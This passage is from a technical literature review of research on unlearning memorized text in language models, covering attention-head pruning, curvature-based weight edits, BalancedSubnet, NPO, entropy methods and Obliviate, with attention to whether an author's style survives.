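For gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning, the share of passages that the model recited in full rose from 22 to 56 percent. In one case, the model recited a California court notice word for word when the researchers replaced its first three words, "NOT TO BE", with "stay".

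The comparison is a little unfair, because the best of 1,000 attempts will nearly always beat a single attempt, and a prompt that extends into the passage reveals part of it. But a user who wants the text can also try 1,000 prompts. The result is weaker evidence about storage, because both fine-tuning methods ran for only ten steps, which may have taught the model only to avoid one response to one prompt, regardless of where the passage was stored.

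Pruning held up better, but the pruned model often produced repetitive text. Given the start of Shakespeare's first sonnet, it soon began repeating a line about the world being a book. With a slightly altered prompt, it wrote "But you, whose beauty is for aye the same", which isn't in the sonnet but sounds like it could be. With a longer prompt, it recited the next lines correctly. The invented line hints that style can survive when recitation fails, but it is only one sample, and the study didn't measure style.

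### Heads, layers and neurons

Other researchers have found small parts of a model that seem essential for recitation. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) compared 442 paragraphs that GPT-Neo 125M recites with 12,422 that it doesn't. One attention head in a low layer stood out because it attends mainly to rare words, which would make good cues. Changing the 0.1 percent of weights with the largest gradients reduced recitation more than changing all the weights, and did less damage to other text. Changing a random 0.1 percent didn't work. However, this is the same sparse fine-tuning that later did badly in the stress tests, and Stoehr and colleagues describe memorization as spread across many layers and components.

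Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, report a much more precise edit. They estimated which weights had contributed most to Pythia's memorization of 64 passages, then set those weights to zero. In the one-billion-parameter model, zeroing about two weights in every 100,000 stopped the model from reproducing the passages. The loss on other training text rose by less than 0.1, which raises perplexity by at most about 10 percent. In models of up to a billion parameters, disabling a single attention head also stopped the reproduction.

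A single head probably doesn't store all 64 passages. More likely, it does something that every recitation requires, and Eichin and colleagues compare it to the copying mechanisms that models develop early in training. Disabling such a head would block access to the passages without removing whatever the model had stored about them elsewhere. The researchers also say it is unclear how their edits affect other predictions.

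Tests that require an exact match make removal look easier than it is. If an edit makes the model choose a wrong token at one step in 20 on average, the model will still recite only about 19 percent of 32-token passages exactly. Many kinds of damage can therefore stop recitation, so it is important to measure what else an edit damages.

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, stopped most recitation without looking for memorized text at all. They searched for attention heads that a model could do without when predicting Wikipedia articles. After they removed 729 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL, the model recited 473 passages instead of 5,540, and its perplexity on Wikipedia improved from 10.08 to 9.16. Removing 729 heads at random reduced recitation to 330 passages but raised perplexity to 146.82. (The paper gives identical recitation counts for removing 558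 heads at random, so one set is probably a mistake.)

They repeated the search with LAMBADA, a test in which a model predicts the last word of a passage from a novel, and removed a different set of 558 heads. GPT-2 XL then recited 1,133 passages and got 61 percent of the last words right, the same as before. Because different sets of heads gave similar results, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro conclude that memorization is distributed across the attention heads. They reported each pruned model's performance only on the kind of text they had used to choose its heads, so the model pruned for Wikipedia could have become much worse at fiction. LAMBADA comes closer to measuring literary ability, but it mostly tests whether a model can follow the story.

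In benchmarks by Chang and colleagues, as described by Suri and colleagues, researchers could locate neurons that contribute to memorization, but removing them often affected other memorized sequences. Later methods select weights by the curvature of the loss, or reserve neurons for repeated text during training ("memorization sinks").

### Guessed text and recalled text

Some of the disagreement over the location of memorization may come from mixing different kinds of passages. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) trained small image-recognition networks to classify passages by Pythia's attention patterns alone. The patterns separated most cleanly into three groups: text the model hadn't memorized, text it could largely guess from the prompt, and text it had to recall. The low layers were especially informative for guessed text and the top layers for recalled text. In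 those top layers, each token of recalled text attended mainly to the few tokens before it.

Dentan and colleagues also found that 54 percent of Stoehr and colleagues' memorized samples were code, which follows strict syntax and is often easy to guess. They suspect that the low-layer head matters mainly for guessing. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) looked for circuits, the smallest sets of connections that reproduce a behaviour. They found that 5 percent or less of GPT-Neo 125M's connections could account for either starting or continuing a recitation. Circuits that start a recitation could also continue it, but the reverse wasn't true. The passages in this study may also be easy to guess, since most of the printed examples are very formulaic one-line biographies of athletes and politicians.

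Eichin and colleagues' results suggest that guessing isn't the whole explanation. They excluded code and repetitive text and still found that the low layers were the most heavily involved. Both findings could be right if low layers process the cues and top layers fill in the words between them. Dentan and colleagues cite an experiment by Menta and colleagues that fits this account. Switching off attention in the top layers reduced recitation and preserved general performance. Dentan and colleagues didn't switch off anything themselves, so their own evidence for the top layers is indirect.

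### Memorized errors that rely on correct reasoning

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied a simpler case, in which memory and general ability give different answers. They trained small models on four-digit addition, with wrong answers in 5 percent of the examples. The models could fit wrong answers such as 3536 + 4028 = 6108 (the correct sum is 7564) only by memorizing them. They first learned to answer these sums correctly and only later memorized the errors. Even after the models had memorized the errors, the researchers could read the correct first digit from a middle layer about half the time, before the final layer replaced it with the wrong one.

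A second task used two-step questions, such as who Adam's mentor has a crush on. When Du and colleagues removed the mentor's identity from the activations, the models also became worse at giving memorized wrong answers, even though a model that has memorized an answer doesn't need to work out who the mentor is. The circuits for memorized answers overlapped heavily with the circuits for correct reasoning and seemed to contain them.

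Recall depended on general ability much more than general ability depended on recall. When the researchers patched the finished addition model with MLP activations from a checkpoint saved before it had memorized the errors, most of the memorized answers disappeared and its accuracy on new sums returned to 100 percent. If recitation and style were related in the same way, removing the memorized text would leave the style intact. However, these models were tiny, each memorized item was one short answer, and the repair required a copy of the model from before it had memorized anything.

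Memorization can still harm general ability if training goes on long enough. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, trained very small models on invented grammars for up to a million steps. The models learned the general rules early, but the larger ones later became worse at applying them to new sentences as they memorized the training examples. The sequence is less clear in Pythia. Eichin and colleagues found that by step 10,000, early in training, it predicted more than 80 percent of the tokens in passages it would later recite. Its scores on a grammar test levelled off at about the same time.

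### Larger models and the question of style

Overall, these experiments suggest that models reconstruct memorized passages, and that the weights also hold some passage-specific information. But the causal evidence comes mostly from models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Nobody appears to have repeated Huang and colleagues' cross-model experiment on a much larger open model. *Apertus* (2025) describes planting literary passages in the training data of models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, but the training method was designed to prevent memorization, and neither model recited the passages.

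The closest evidence comes from *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, in which Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) studied 20 models from six families, with up to 32 billion parameters. They disabled one attention head at a time and ranked the heads by their effect on recitation. In OLMo 3 32B, the top fifth of heads overlapped by 97 percent between memorized passages from the same domain, such as code or legal text, but by only 22 percent between domains, compared with 11 percent for random choices. About 1.4 percent of heads were important in every domain. The important heads were also at different depths in different model families, so a developer probably couldn't use their locations in one model to find them in another.

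Newer and larger models also memorize different kinds of text. Chen and colleagues classified 5.5 percent of the memorized sequences in Pythia 1B as free prose, compared with 48 percent in OLMo 3 32B. The models had different training data, so size may not be the main reason. Still, results from small models may apply more to code and boilerplate than to novels.

None of these studies tested whether a model could still write in an author's style after an intervention. Shuffling a passage removes nearly all of the structure that general language ability helps a model predict, and that ability includes grammar, stock phrases and factual knowledge as well as style. *FictionalQA* (2025) notes that models very often learn facts and styles without memorizing the documents verbatim. Nobody has directly tested the reverse, whether a model needs to know Dickens's style to recite him.

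Chen and colleagues' domain-specific heads are the most likely to be involved in both recitation and style. A head that matters for reciting legal text may be one that the model uses for all legal text, including new documents. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was so because they ranked heads only on memorized passages. If the same heads help the model write new text in that genre, removing them to stop recitation would also damage its style.

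## Editing weights to remove memorized text

The interventions in the last section targeted attention heads, neurons or single weights. Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, instead split a model's weight matrices into components (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025, *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*). They ranked the components by how much they matter across a large sample of text and deleted the lowest-ranked ones, which stopped most recitation. This kind of edit might spare style, because far more texts share a style than share a memorized page.

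### Loss curvature

The loss measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives each correct token, and perplexity is its exponential. Curvature describes how fast the loss rises when the weights move away from the values they had at the end of training. For a small step of size $\delta$ in a direction $v$,

$$L(\theta+\delta v)\approx L(\theta)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,h_v\,\delta^2,$$

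where $\theta$ stands for the trained weights and $h_v$ is the curvature in that direction. (The formula assumes that training ended near a low point, where the loss has no slope.) A direction is a combined change to many weights at once. If the curvature is 100, a step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5. If it is 0.1, the same step raises the loss by only 0.0005.

Earlier research found that the loss on a single memorized example is sharply curved, because a small change to the weights breaks exact recall. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) supports this for image generators. It reports that curvature at the training images rises as a model memorizes them, but it doesn't show how often the model will copy a particular image.

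Merullo and colleagues averaged the loss over many texts instead, which reverses the pattern. Suppose a sample contains 10,000 texts, and one direction in the weights matters only for reciting a single page of *Bleak House*. Its curvature is 100 on that page and zero on every other text, so its average is 0.01. Another direction helps the model make verbs agree with their subjects and has a curvature of 2 on every text, so its average is also 2. The first direction's curvature is 50 times the second's on the Dickens page, but only 1/200 of it on average. Directions that each matter for only one passage therefore rank among the flattest, and an editor can find them without knowing which passages they affect.

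### The K-FAC approximation and the edit

Computing the curvature exactly is impractical for a large model, because the full calculation needs a number for every pair of weights. A matrix with 4,096 inputs and 11,008 outputs has 45 million weights and about 2 quadrillion pairs. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) replaces this table with two much smaller ones:

$$A=\mathbb{E}[aa^\top],\qquad G=\mathbb{E}[gg^\top],\qquad F\approx G\otimes A.$$

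Here $a$ is the activation that enters the weight matrix, and $g$ is the gradient at its output, which measures how the loss changes with that output. $A$ records which input patterns are common, $G$ records which output changes the loss is sensitive to, and $F$ is the approximate curvature. For the matrix above, $A$ and $G$ together have about 138 million entries. *CrispEdit* (2026) uses the same compact approximation, but to add new information to a model through low-curvature directions so that the rest of its behaviour changes little.

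The eigenvectors of each of the two small matrices are its natural directions, and the eigenvalues give the strength of each direction. Pairing an output direction $u_i$ with an input direction $v_j$ gives one component of the weight matrix, which responds to the pattern $v_j$ in the input and adds the pattern $u_i$ to the output. The component's approximate curvature is the product of the two eigenvalues, $\lambda_i\mu_j$, so it ranks high in curvature only if its input pattern is common and its output pattern affects the loss.

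Suppose $G$ has eigenvalues 4 and 1 and $A$ has eigenvalues 3 and 1. The four products add up to 20. The last column gives an invented weight for each component.

| Output eigenvalue | Input eigenvalue | Product | Running share of total | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 60% | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 80% | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 95% | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 3 |

To keep 60 percent of the curvature, the editor needs only the first component and sets the other three weights to zero. Keeping 75 percent requires the first two components, which together hold 80 percent. The largest weight, 3, is set to zero in both cases because the ranking depends on curvature, not weight size. A program then converts the result back into an ordinary weight matrix of the same size.

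Merullo and colleagues applied this method to OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data. They estimated $A$ and $G$ from about 20 million tokens of training text and edited two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25, keeping 60 percent of the curvature. Before editing, they checked that the ranking separated memorized passages from other text. At the input to the layer 22 MLP, memorized passages activated the bottom half of the directions 23 percent more strongly than other text did, while other text activated the top tenth 26 percent more strongly.

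The edit itself doesn't require a list of memorized passages, but the researchers used one to choose the layers and the 60 percent threshold, so the method still depends on labelled data.

### BalancedSubnet, a learned mask

They compared their edit with BalancedSubnet, a method introduced in *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024). BalancedSubnet needs both a forget set and a retain set. It trains a mask that switches off some of the model's weights and leaves the others unchanged. Training favours masks that raise the loss on the forget set and penalizes those that also raise it on the retain set. Without that penalty, which an earlier version called Subnet lacked, the mask tends to switch off weights that the model also needs for other text.

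Sakarvadia and colleagues developed it on TinyMem, a collection of small models that they trained on number sequences or Wikipedia after corrupting a few of the training examples. In some examples, they shifted random items by one, so that 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 might become 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 11. In others, they replaced everything after a trigger with a single repeated token. A model can reproduce these errors only by memorizing them.

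Of the 17 methods compared, BalancedSubnet gave the best trade-off among those that edit a finished model. In a four-layer Wikipedia model that reproduced every triggered sequence before editing, BalancedSubnet removed all the sequences but raised perplexity from 63.2 to 71.9. The ten other unlearning methods left at least 93 percent of the sequences in place. Further training on uncorrupted text also removed every sequence and lowered perplexity to about 58, but it took four times as long as BalancedSubnet.

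Memorization is easy to separate from style in TinyMem because corrupted text follows none of the patterns around it. A page of Dickens follows nearly all of the patterns in his other books, so results on the larger Pythia models, whose memorized passages come from ordinary training data, are more relevant. Sakarvadia and colleagues reduced the share of test passages recited by the 6.9-billion-parameter model from 89 to 6.5 percent, while its perplexity rose from 19.5 to 22.7.

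That result has proved hard to reproduce. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* includes a rerun in which BalancedSubnet left 86.7 percent of the passages in the same model. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the rerun left only 5.9 percent, but perplexity was 31.5, compared with 23.0 in the original experiment. The method's results seem to depend heavily on its settings.

### Results on OLMo-2

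Merullo and colleagues tested recall on two sets of text that OLMo-2 7B recited almost perfectly before the edit. For passages from its pretraining data, the model received a 64-token prompt and had to produce the next 48 tokens. For historical quotations, which neither method used for fitting, it had to supply the last eight tokens.

| Method | Pretraining passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity |
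|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Curvature edit (K-FAC) | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Removing weak singular components | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

Goodfire's own summary, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, describes the pretraining passages as ones that both methods had trained on. But according to the paper's appendix, the researchers held these passages out and used a separate half of the collection for fitting.

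The curvature edit's main advantage, as the quotations show, is that it also suppresses text nobody listed for removal. Exact recall is much easier for 8 tokens than for 48, so the two columns aren't directly comparable. But edit distance, which adjusts for length, shows the same contrast. On a scale where 0 is a perfect copy, the curvature edit scored 0.70 on the pretraining passages and 0.63 on the quotations, while BalancedSubnet scored 0.86 and 0.18.

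The last row of the table weakens the case for using curvature in particular. A singular value decomposition splits a weight matrix into components by strength, without using any text. Removing the weak components from a single layer worked about as well as the curvature edit. The gap was wider in the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, which still reproduced 39.6 percent of the quotations after this removal, compared with 27.7 percent after the curvature edit, at nearly the same perplexity. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the strong components may happen to align with the common input patterns, but they didn't test this directly.

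BalancedSubnet's outputs also show that a low recall score can be misleading. Given the opening of a memorized passage, the edited 7B model often wrote "measure measure measure", and it sometimes did the same after harmless prompts such as "The opposite of up is". The curvature-edited model usually wrote something sensible, as a model retrained without the passages would have. It also resisted the altered prompts of Huang and colleagues fairly well. They raised its average exact match from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens, a much smaller rise than after gradient ascent.

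Since the curvature edit has no forget set, a developer can't use it to remove one novel and keep other memorized text. It reduces recitation in general, including of text that users want recited, such as scripture or a famous speech. The reduction is also uneven, and both sizes of OLMo-2 could still continue the preamble to the US Constitution after the edit, possibly because so many documents quote the preamble that its directions aren't flat on average.

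### From recitation to reasoning

The edit damaged other abilities by very different amounts. Merullo and colleagues compared the edited 7B model's scores with those of the original:

| Ability | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic and mathematics | 66–74% |
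| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The loss in mathematics came largely from calculation errors. In one word problem, the edited model used the same steps as the original and correctly worked out that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but then added them up to 220 instead of 260. Its score on a set of university-level mathematics questions fell from 23.4 to 15.8 percent, while its score on the computer science questions from the same test stayed at about 26 percent. Its score on evaluating true-or-false expressions rose from 76.4 to 81.2 percent.

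The damage to factual recall depended on how common the fact was. Accuracy changed by a few points or not at all on frequent relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78 percent on the rarest, such as the head of a company.

Merullo and colleagues could partly predict the order in the table from the model's activations. Memorized passages activated the low-curvature components about 1.6 times as strongly as science questions that came with a relevant fact, and the edit barely affected performance on those questions. Arithmetic problems activated the low-curvature components more than ordinary text did. The researchers leave open whether this is because the model memorized many sums or because it calculates with precise machinery that little other text uses.

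### Where style might fall

Merullo and colleagues did not measure style, but they found that the edit preserved what many texts share and damaged what few texts use. The conventions of news reports or Victorian fiction appear in a huge number of documents, so these results suggest that the components behind them would have high average curvature and survive the edit.

An individual author's style is a harder case. If an author's books made up one token in 100,000 of the training data, a sample of 20 million tokens would contain about 200 tokens of that author, less than a page. Any component used only for that author would look as flat as one that stored a memorized paragraph. Most of an author's style probably doesn't need such components, because other writers use the same devices, such as Dickens's parallel clauses and comic names. But few writers may combine those devices as Dickens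 did, so an edited model asked to imitate him could write more like a generic Victorian novelist. The style of someone who published a single obscure book would be more vulnerable to the edit, much like the name of a company's chief executive.

A simple mathematical model by Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, shows how this could happen. They fitted a linear model to $n$ examples with $r$ useful features and $d$ "barcode" features, random numbers that identify an example and carry no other information. Each barcode feature has a variance of 1. A useful feature blends into the barcodes if its own variance is below

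$$1+\sqrt{\frac{d}{n-r}}.$$

With 100 barcode features and $n-r=400$, the threshold is 1.5. A useful feature with a variance of 1.3 is below the threshold, so it would mix with the noise, and deleting the low-variance directions would remove some of the feature along with some of the noise. When few of the training labels were wrong, deleting nothing gave the best predictions.

The available measurements give little evidence about which outcome is more likely. Perplexity rose by 20 percent on a mixed collection of text, but an average like that can hide a large loss in one genre. The edit also changed the order of the model's ten most likely next tokens more than BalancedSubnet did, with a similarity to the original of 0.91 compared with 0.97. This matters because style depends heavily on the choice between several acceptable words. Two of the reasoning tests are slightly closer to style,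 though they involve judging sentences rather than writing them. The edited model kept 94 percent of its original score on choosing the natural order of adjectives and 98 percent on recognizing sarcasm.

Merullo and colleagues also print sample outputs. One prompt ends with the opening words of a poem by Emily Dickinson. The original 7B model continued the poem from memory. The edited model wrote "go!The Earth—is what I know!Heaven", which has Dickinson's dashes and something like her rhythm, but not her words. Given the first words of *Harry Potter*, the edited model put Privet Drive in London and then returned to almost the original sentence. The smaller edited model moved the Dursleys to a village in Bedfordshire. After the witches' line "Double, double toil and trouble" from *Macbeth*, both models repeated the line. The Dickinson sample is what we would expect to see if a model could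 lose its recall of a text and keep the style, but the prompt named the poet and included one of her dashes, which the model could have imitated.

### Can this fit with the evidence for entanglement?

Huang and colleagues found that a control model could produce many memorized tokens with its own components, even though these had never been trained on the passage. *Position* (2026), which calls for more research on how models develop during training, gives this as the reason unlearning attempts often make a model worse overall. Merullo and colleagues seem to show the opposite, since their edit removed most recitation and left logical reasoning intact.

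Both findings can be true if recitation depends on general ability much more than the reverse, as Du and colleagues found in small models that had memorized wrong sums. The low-curvature components could then hold either complete passages or just the cues for rebuilding them, so the edit's results fit both the separate-storage and reconstruction hypotheses.

Another possible explanation is that exact recall is fragile, and mild damage anywhere in the model could have produced a similar score. Deleting random components until perplexity rose to the same level would help test this.

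Experiments with image classifiers make general damage a less likely explanation. Merullo and colleagues trained a classifier with wrong labels on 10 percent of its images. After the curvature edit, the classifier gave the memorized wrong label to 3.5 percent of these images, down from 81.6 percent, and the correct label to 66.5 percent, up from 10.5 percent. Its accuracy on new images also rose from 67.0 to 71.7 percent, whereas general damage would have lowered it. Apparently, the classifier had learned to recognize the mislabelled images correctly, but the memorized labels had been overriding that knowledge.

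Bernstein and colleagues found similar effects in small networks, where they could calculate each layer's curvature exactly, so the effects don't come from the K-FAC approximation. They made one image classifier memorize random noise. With only the 45 sharpest directions kept in its first layer, the classifier had nearly full accuracy on real images but gave the learned label to less than 30 percent of the noise images. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as the researchers restored more directions. They also tested small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on a regression task. Memorization had made the model worse at handling new problems. Editing an MLP restored about half of the lost ability, while editing the attention in the same layer only did harm.

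The choice of text for measuring curvature may matter just as much. Bernstein and colleagues got a much cleaner separation when they calculated curvature only from correctly labelled images. When they included mislabelled images, the separation across the whole network largely disappeared. For a language model, this suggests leaving known memorized passages out of the sample. A developer who wanted to protect Dickens's style could also add a lot of his other writing, which should raise the average curvature of whatever the model uses to imitate him. Nobody seems to have tried this.

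However, a memorized page of a novel has much more in common with the author's other pages than random noise or wrong labels have with the rest of the data. Bernstein and colleagues warn that the pattern may differ for larger models and for memorized content that is meaningful or spread across many examples. An author's most typical passages fit that description, and recall of them would be the hardest to separate from knowledge of the author's style.

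### Whether the edit would last

Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have fully removed the memorized text, and they expect it would tend to resurface after further training. No published study appears to have tested whether this happens after the curvature edit.

The nearest evidence comes from Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, who studied factual questions and not verbatim text. They split a model's activations into directions by how much they vary across the forget set. Most unlearning methods changed mainly the dominant directions, and retraining on part of the forget set often reversed more than 90 percent of that change. Changes along the minor directions were more durable. According to their analysis, the share of a change that retraining reverses is roughly

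$$1-e^{-c\,\sigma^2 T},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance along the direction, $T$ is the number of training steps and $c$ is a constant. If $cT=1$, a direction with a variance of 4 recovers 98 percent of the way and one with a variance of 0.1 recovers about 10 percent. When Xiao and colleagues kept the dominant directions out of one of the stronger unlearning methods, the model's accuracy on cybersecurity questions after retraining was 31.6 percent instead of 37.2.

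The curvature edit also works on minor directions, so it might last longer than most unlearning. The comparison is loose because a component with a very common input pattern can still have low curvature if its output hardly affects the loss. Further training might restore such a component quickly.

Studies of other weight edits are less encouraging. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning usually weakens edits that change a model's facts. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a method called MEMIT, which rewrites the weights that store an association, made a small model about 10,000 times less likely to produce memorized text, but a probe could still identify the memorized passages perfectly from the activations. The probe may have detected only that the model still recognized how the passages began, but even then, a very low recall score doesn't guarantee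 that every trace is gone.

Whether later training would bring back the memorized text matters in practice because a developer would probably want to repair the model after the edit. Goodfire calls the method "heavy-handed" and asks whether developers could then restore useful abilities such as arithmetic with further training. Arithmetic problems contain no passages from novels, so if training on them also restored the recitation, that would be benign relearning.

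## Unlearning by further training: methods and benchmark results

The weight edits in the last section deleted parts of a finished model. Most unlearning methods instead train the model further, with a loss that makes it less likely to produce the forget set. Researchers have tested these methods much more widely than weight edits, but nearly always by asking the model questions or counting the words it copies.

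### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent, which Huang and colleagues included in their tests of altered prompts, runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set. If $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to a passage $y$ after a prompt $x$, gradient ascent minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

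Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because it minimizes the logarithm of the correct token's probability, and that logarithm has no lower limit. The pressure also grows as the model forgets. A model gives each possible next token a score and then converts the scores into probabilities. Gradient ascent pushes down the correct token's score with a strength of $1-p$, where $p$ is that token's probability. The strength is 0.01 when the probability is 99 percent and 0.99 when it has fallen to 1 percent.

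Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) proved in *Negative Preference Optimization* that, for a simple classifier, gradient ascent keeps moving the weights away from their starting point at a steady rate. A language model uses the same weights for other text, so it soon gets worse at everything, which they call catastrophic collapse. When they tried to make a model forget two invented authors, the results were best after six steps of gradient ascent and then deteriorated rapidly. A developer could stop training early, but the researchers found no pattern in when to stop.

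Most methods therefore add a second term that rewards good predictions on the retain set, much as BalancedSubnet does. This often isn't enough when the forget set is large.

### Negative preference optimization

Negative preference optimization (NPO) is Zhang, Lin and colleagues' solution to the collapse. It adapts a technique that trains chatbots on pairs of better and worse answers, but uses only the worse ones, which here are the passages in the forget set. Let $r$ be a passage's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning:

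$$r=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta)=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

The constant $\beta$ controls how soon the method eases off. As $r$ approaches zero, so does the loss, and there is nothing more to gain. Differentiating gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

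The last factor is the gradient from gradient ascent, so NPO makes the same adjustments but multiplies them by a weight that shrinks as the passage becomes less likely. With $\beta=0.1$, a common setting, the weight starts at 1 and falls to about 0.54 once the passage's log-probability has dropped by 10, and to about 0.013 once it has dropped by 50.

For a 50-token passage in which the model originally gave each token a probability of 0.99, a fall of 10 in log-probability cuts the chance of a full recitation from 60 percent to about one in 36,000. After a fall of 50, the model gives each correct token a probability of about 0.36 on average, which is plausible for a text it has never seen. The weight depends on the total log-probability of the passage, not the average per token. If the program treats 500 tokens as one example, the total has fallen by 50 when each token's probability is still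 about 0.90, and NPO nearly stops there. NPO may therefore leave more of the text in the model when the examples are long.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that after unlearning with NPO and a retain term, Llama 2 answered questions about forgotten authors with fluent but false sentences that followed the usual template. They suggest that the retain term preserves the templates and linguistic structure while NPO removes the facts. If so, the model kept the form of its answers, which resembles keeping style. However, GPT-4 had written the answers about all the authors, so the retain set was full of examples in the same form. The equivalent for Dickens would be to unlearn *Bleak House* while training on his other novels.

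### Making the model less certain

Other methods make the model's next-token predictions less certain without pushing them away from any particular token. In *Get Confused Cautiously*, Zhang, Liu and Patras (2024) raised the entropy of the model's predictions on the forget set. Entropy is $-\sum_v p_v\log p_v$, where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$, and it is highest when every token is equally likely. Their method (EMSO) changes only two blocks of weights at each update, chosen because they strongly affect entropy and because raising entropy there works against memorization.

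They trained GPT-Neo models to forget 15,000 passages of 200 tokens each, and compared EMSO with Deliberate Imagination, a self-distillation method in which a model learns from altered versions of its own predictions. The table gives their results for the 2.7-billion-parameter model. MAUVE measures how closely a body of generated text resembles human writing, with 1 as the best score.

| Method | Memorized tokens predicted correctly | MAUVE | Perplexity |
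|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 0.790 | 13.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0% | 0.010 | 2.1 |
| Deliberate Imagination | 79.2% | 0.692 | 22.8 |
| EMSO | 70.1% | 0.713 | 19.1 |

The low perplexity after gradient ascent is misleading because the model had begun to repeat the same tokens, and repetition is easy to predict. EMSO did better than Deliberate Imagination on all three measures, but the model still predicted 70 percent of the tokens correctly. A model could guess some of these without memorization, but the researchers acknowledge that they didn't fully erase every passage.

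The methods also damaged writing more than reasoning. In the models that didn't collapse, average accuracy on six reasoning tests changed by no more than 3 percent, while the quality of the generated text, as measured by MAUVE, often fell considerably. A developer who checked only question-answering scores could easily miss damage to style. MAUVE doesn't measure any particular author's style, but it comes closer than a reasoning test does.

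The choice of weights to change also mattered. In the smallest model, raising entropy by updating all the weights removed about as much memorization as EMSO but lowered MAUVE to 0.387, compared with 0.602 for EMSO. Changing two randomly chosen blocks had very little effect. Applying gradient ascent to the selected blocks still made the model collapse, so choosing the weights well doesn't make up for a bad loss function.

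### Obliviate and exact wording

Russinovich and Salem (2025), in *Obliviate*, aimed only to stop a model from reproducing exact wording. They wanted it to keep its knowledge of the work, so that it could still answer questions about Harry Potter. (Xu and colleagues' OBLIVIATE is a different method.)

Obliviate selects tokens at regular intervals in a memorized passage, usually one after every five. At each selected token, it takes the model's ten most likely predictions, removes the top one and rescales the others to add up to 1. Suppose that after "where it flows among green" the model gives "aits" 0.90, "fields" 0.05, "banks" 0.03 and "trees" 0.02. The new training target is 0.50 for "fields", 0.30 for "banks" and 0.20 for "trees". At the tokens in between, a second loss keeps the predictions close to the original ones. Obliviate skips any token to which the model gives a probability of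 1, because the alternatives would be arbitrary.

Russinovich and Salem tested Llama 3.1 8B and its chat version, Qwen 2.5 7B and Yi 1.5 6B. They first trained each model to recite ten new articles of about 380 words each. After unlearning with Obliviate, the longest stretch that the output shared with an article fell from more than 360 words to four or five. (They call this the longest common subsequence, but a subsequence can skip words, and two English texts of that length would share far more than five, so the figures must count consecutive words.) They then removed passages that the original models had memorized from ten famous books, including *Great Expectations* and *A Tale of Two Cities*, after which the longest match was two to five words.

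A model that recited the article but changed every sixth word would also produce matches of four or five words. The edit distance, which rose from 5 or 6 words to just over 60, doesn't rule this out. However, the number of shared word pairs also dropped sharply, and the text in the printed sample continues completely differently from the article. Another test supports removal of at least the exact wording. To produce the opening sentences of *Harry Potter*, the chat model needed prompts about as long as those for reworded sentences it had never seen.

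Scores on standard tests fell only slightly. Russinovich and Salem report a drop of less than 1 percent, but their tables show that Qwen's score on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, fell by about two percentage points in both experiments. Without the second loss term in training, the model became much worse. When the researchers changed every token instead of one in six, Llama's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 7 percent and the model tended to repeat words.

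None of these tests measured style. In principle, Obliviate should do little harm to style, because it doesn't change the relative order of the alternatives. The researchers removed passages from two Dickens novels, so they could easily have also asked the models for new prose in his style. They say that the method is meant for ordinary use and that a determined user could still extract information about the text.

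### What the benchmarks measure

Russinovich had previously tried to remove much more. In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), he and Ronen Eldan tried to make a model forget the whole series by training it on text that replaced the true details with plausible substitutes. This became the best-known early example of unlearning a book. But in *MUSE* (2024), Lee, Huang and colleagues argue that the evaluation in *Who's Harry Potter?*, like others at the time, relied too much on question answering.

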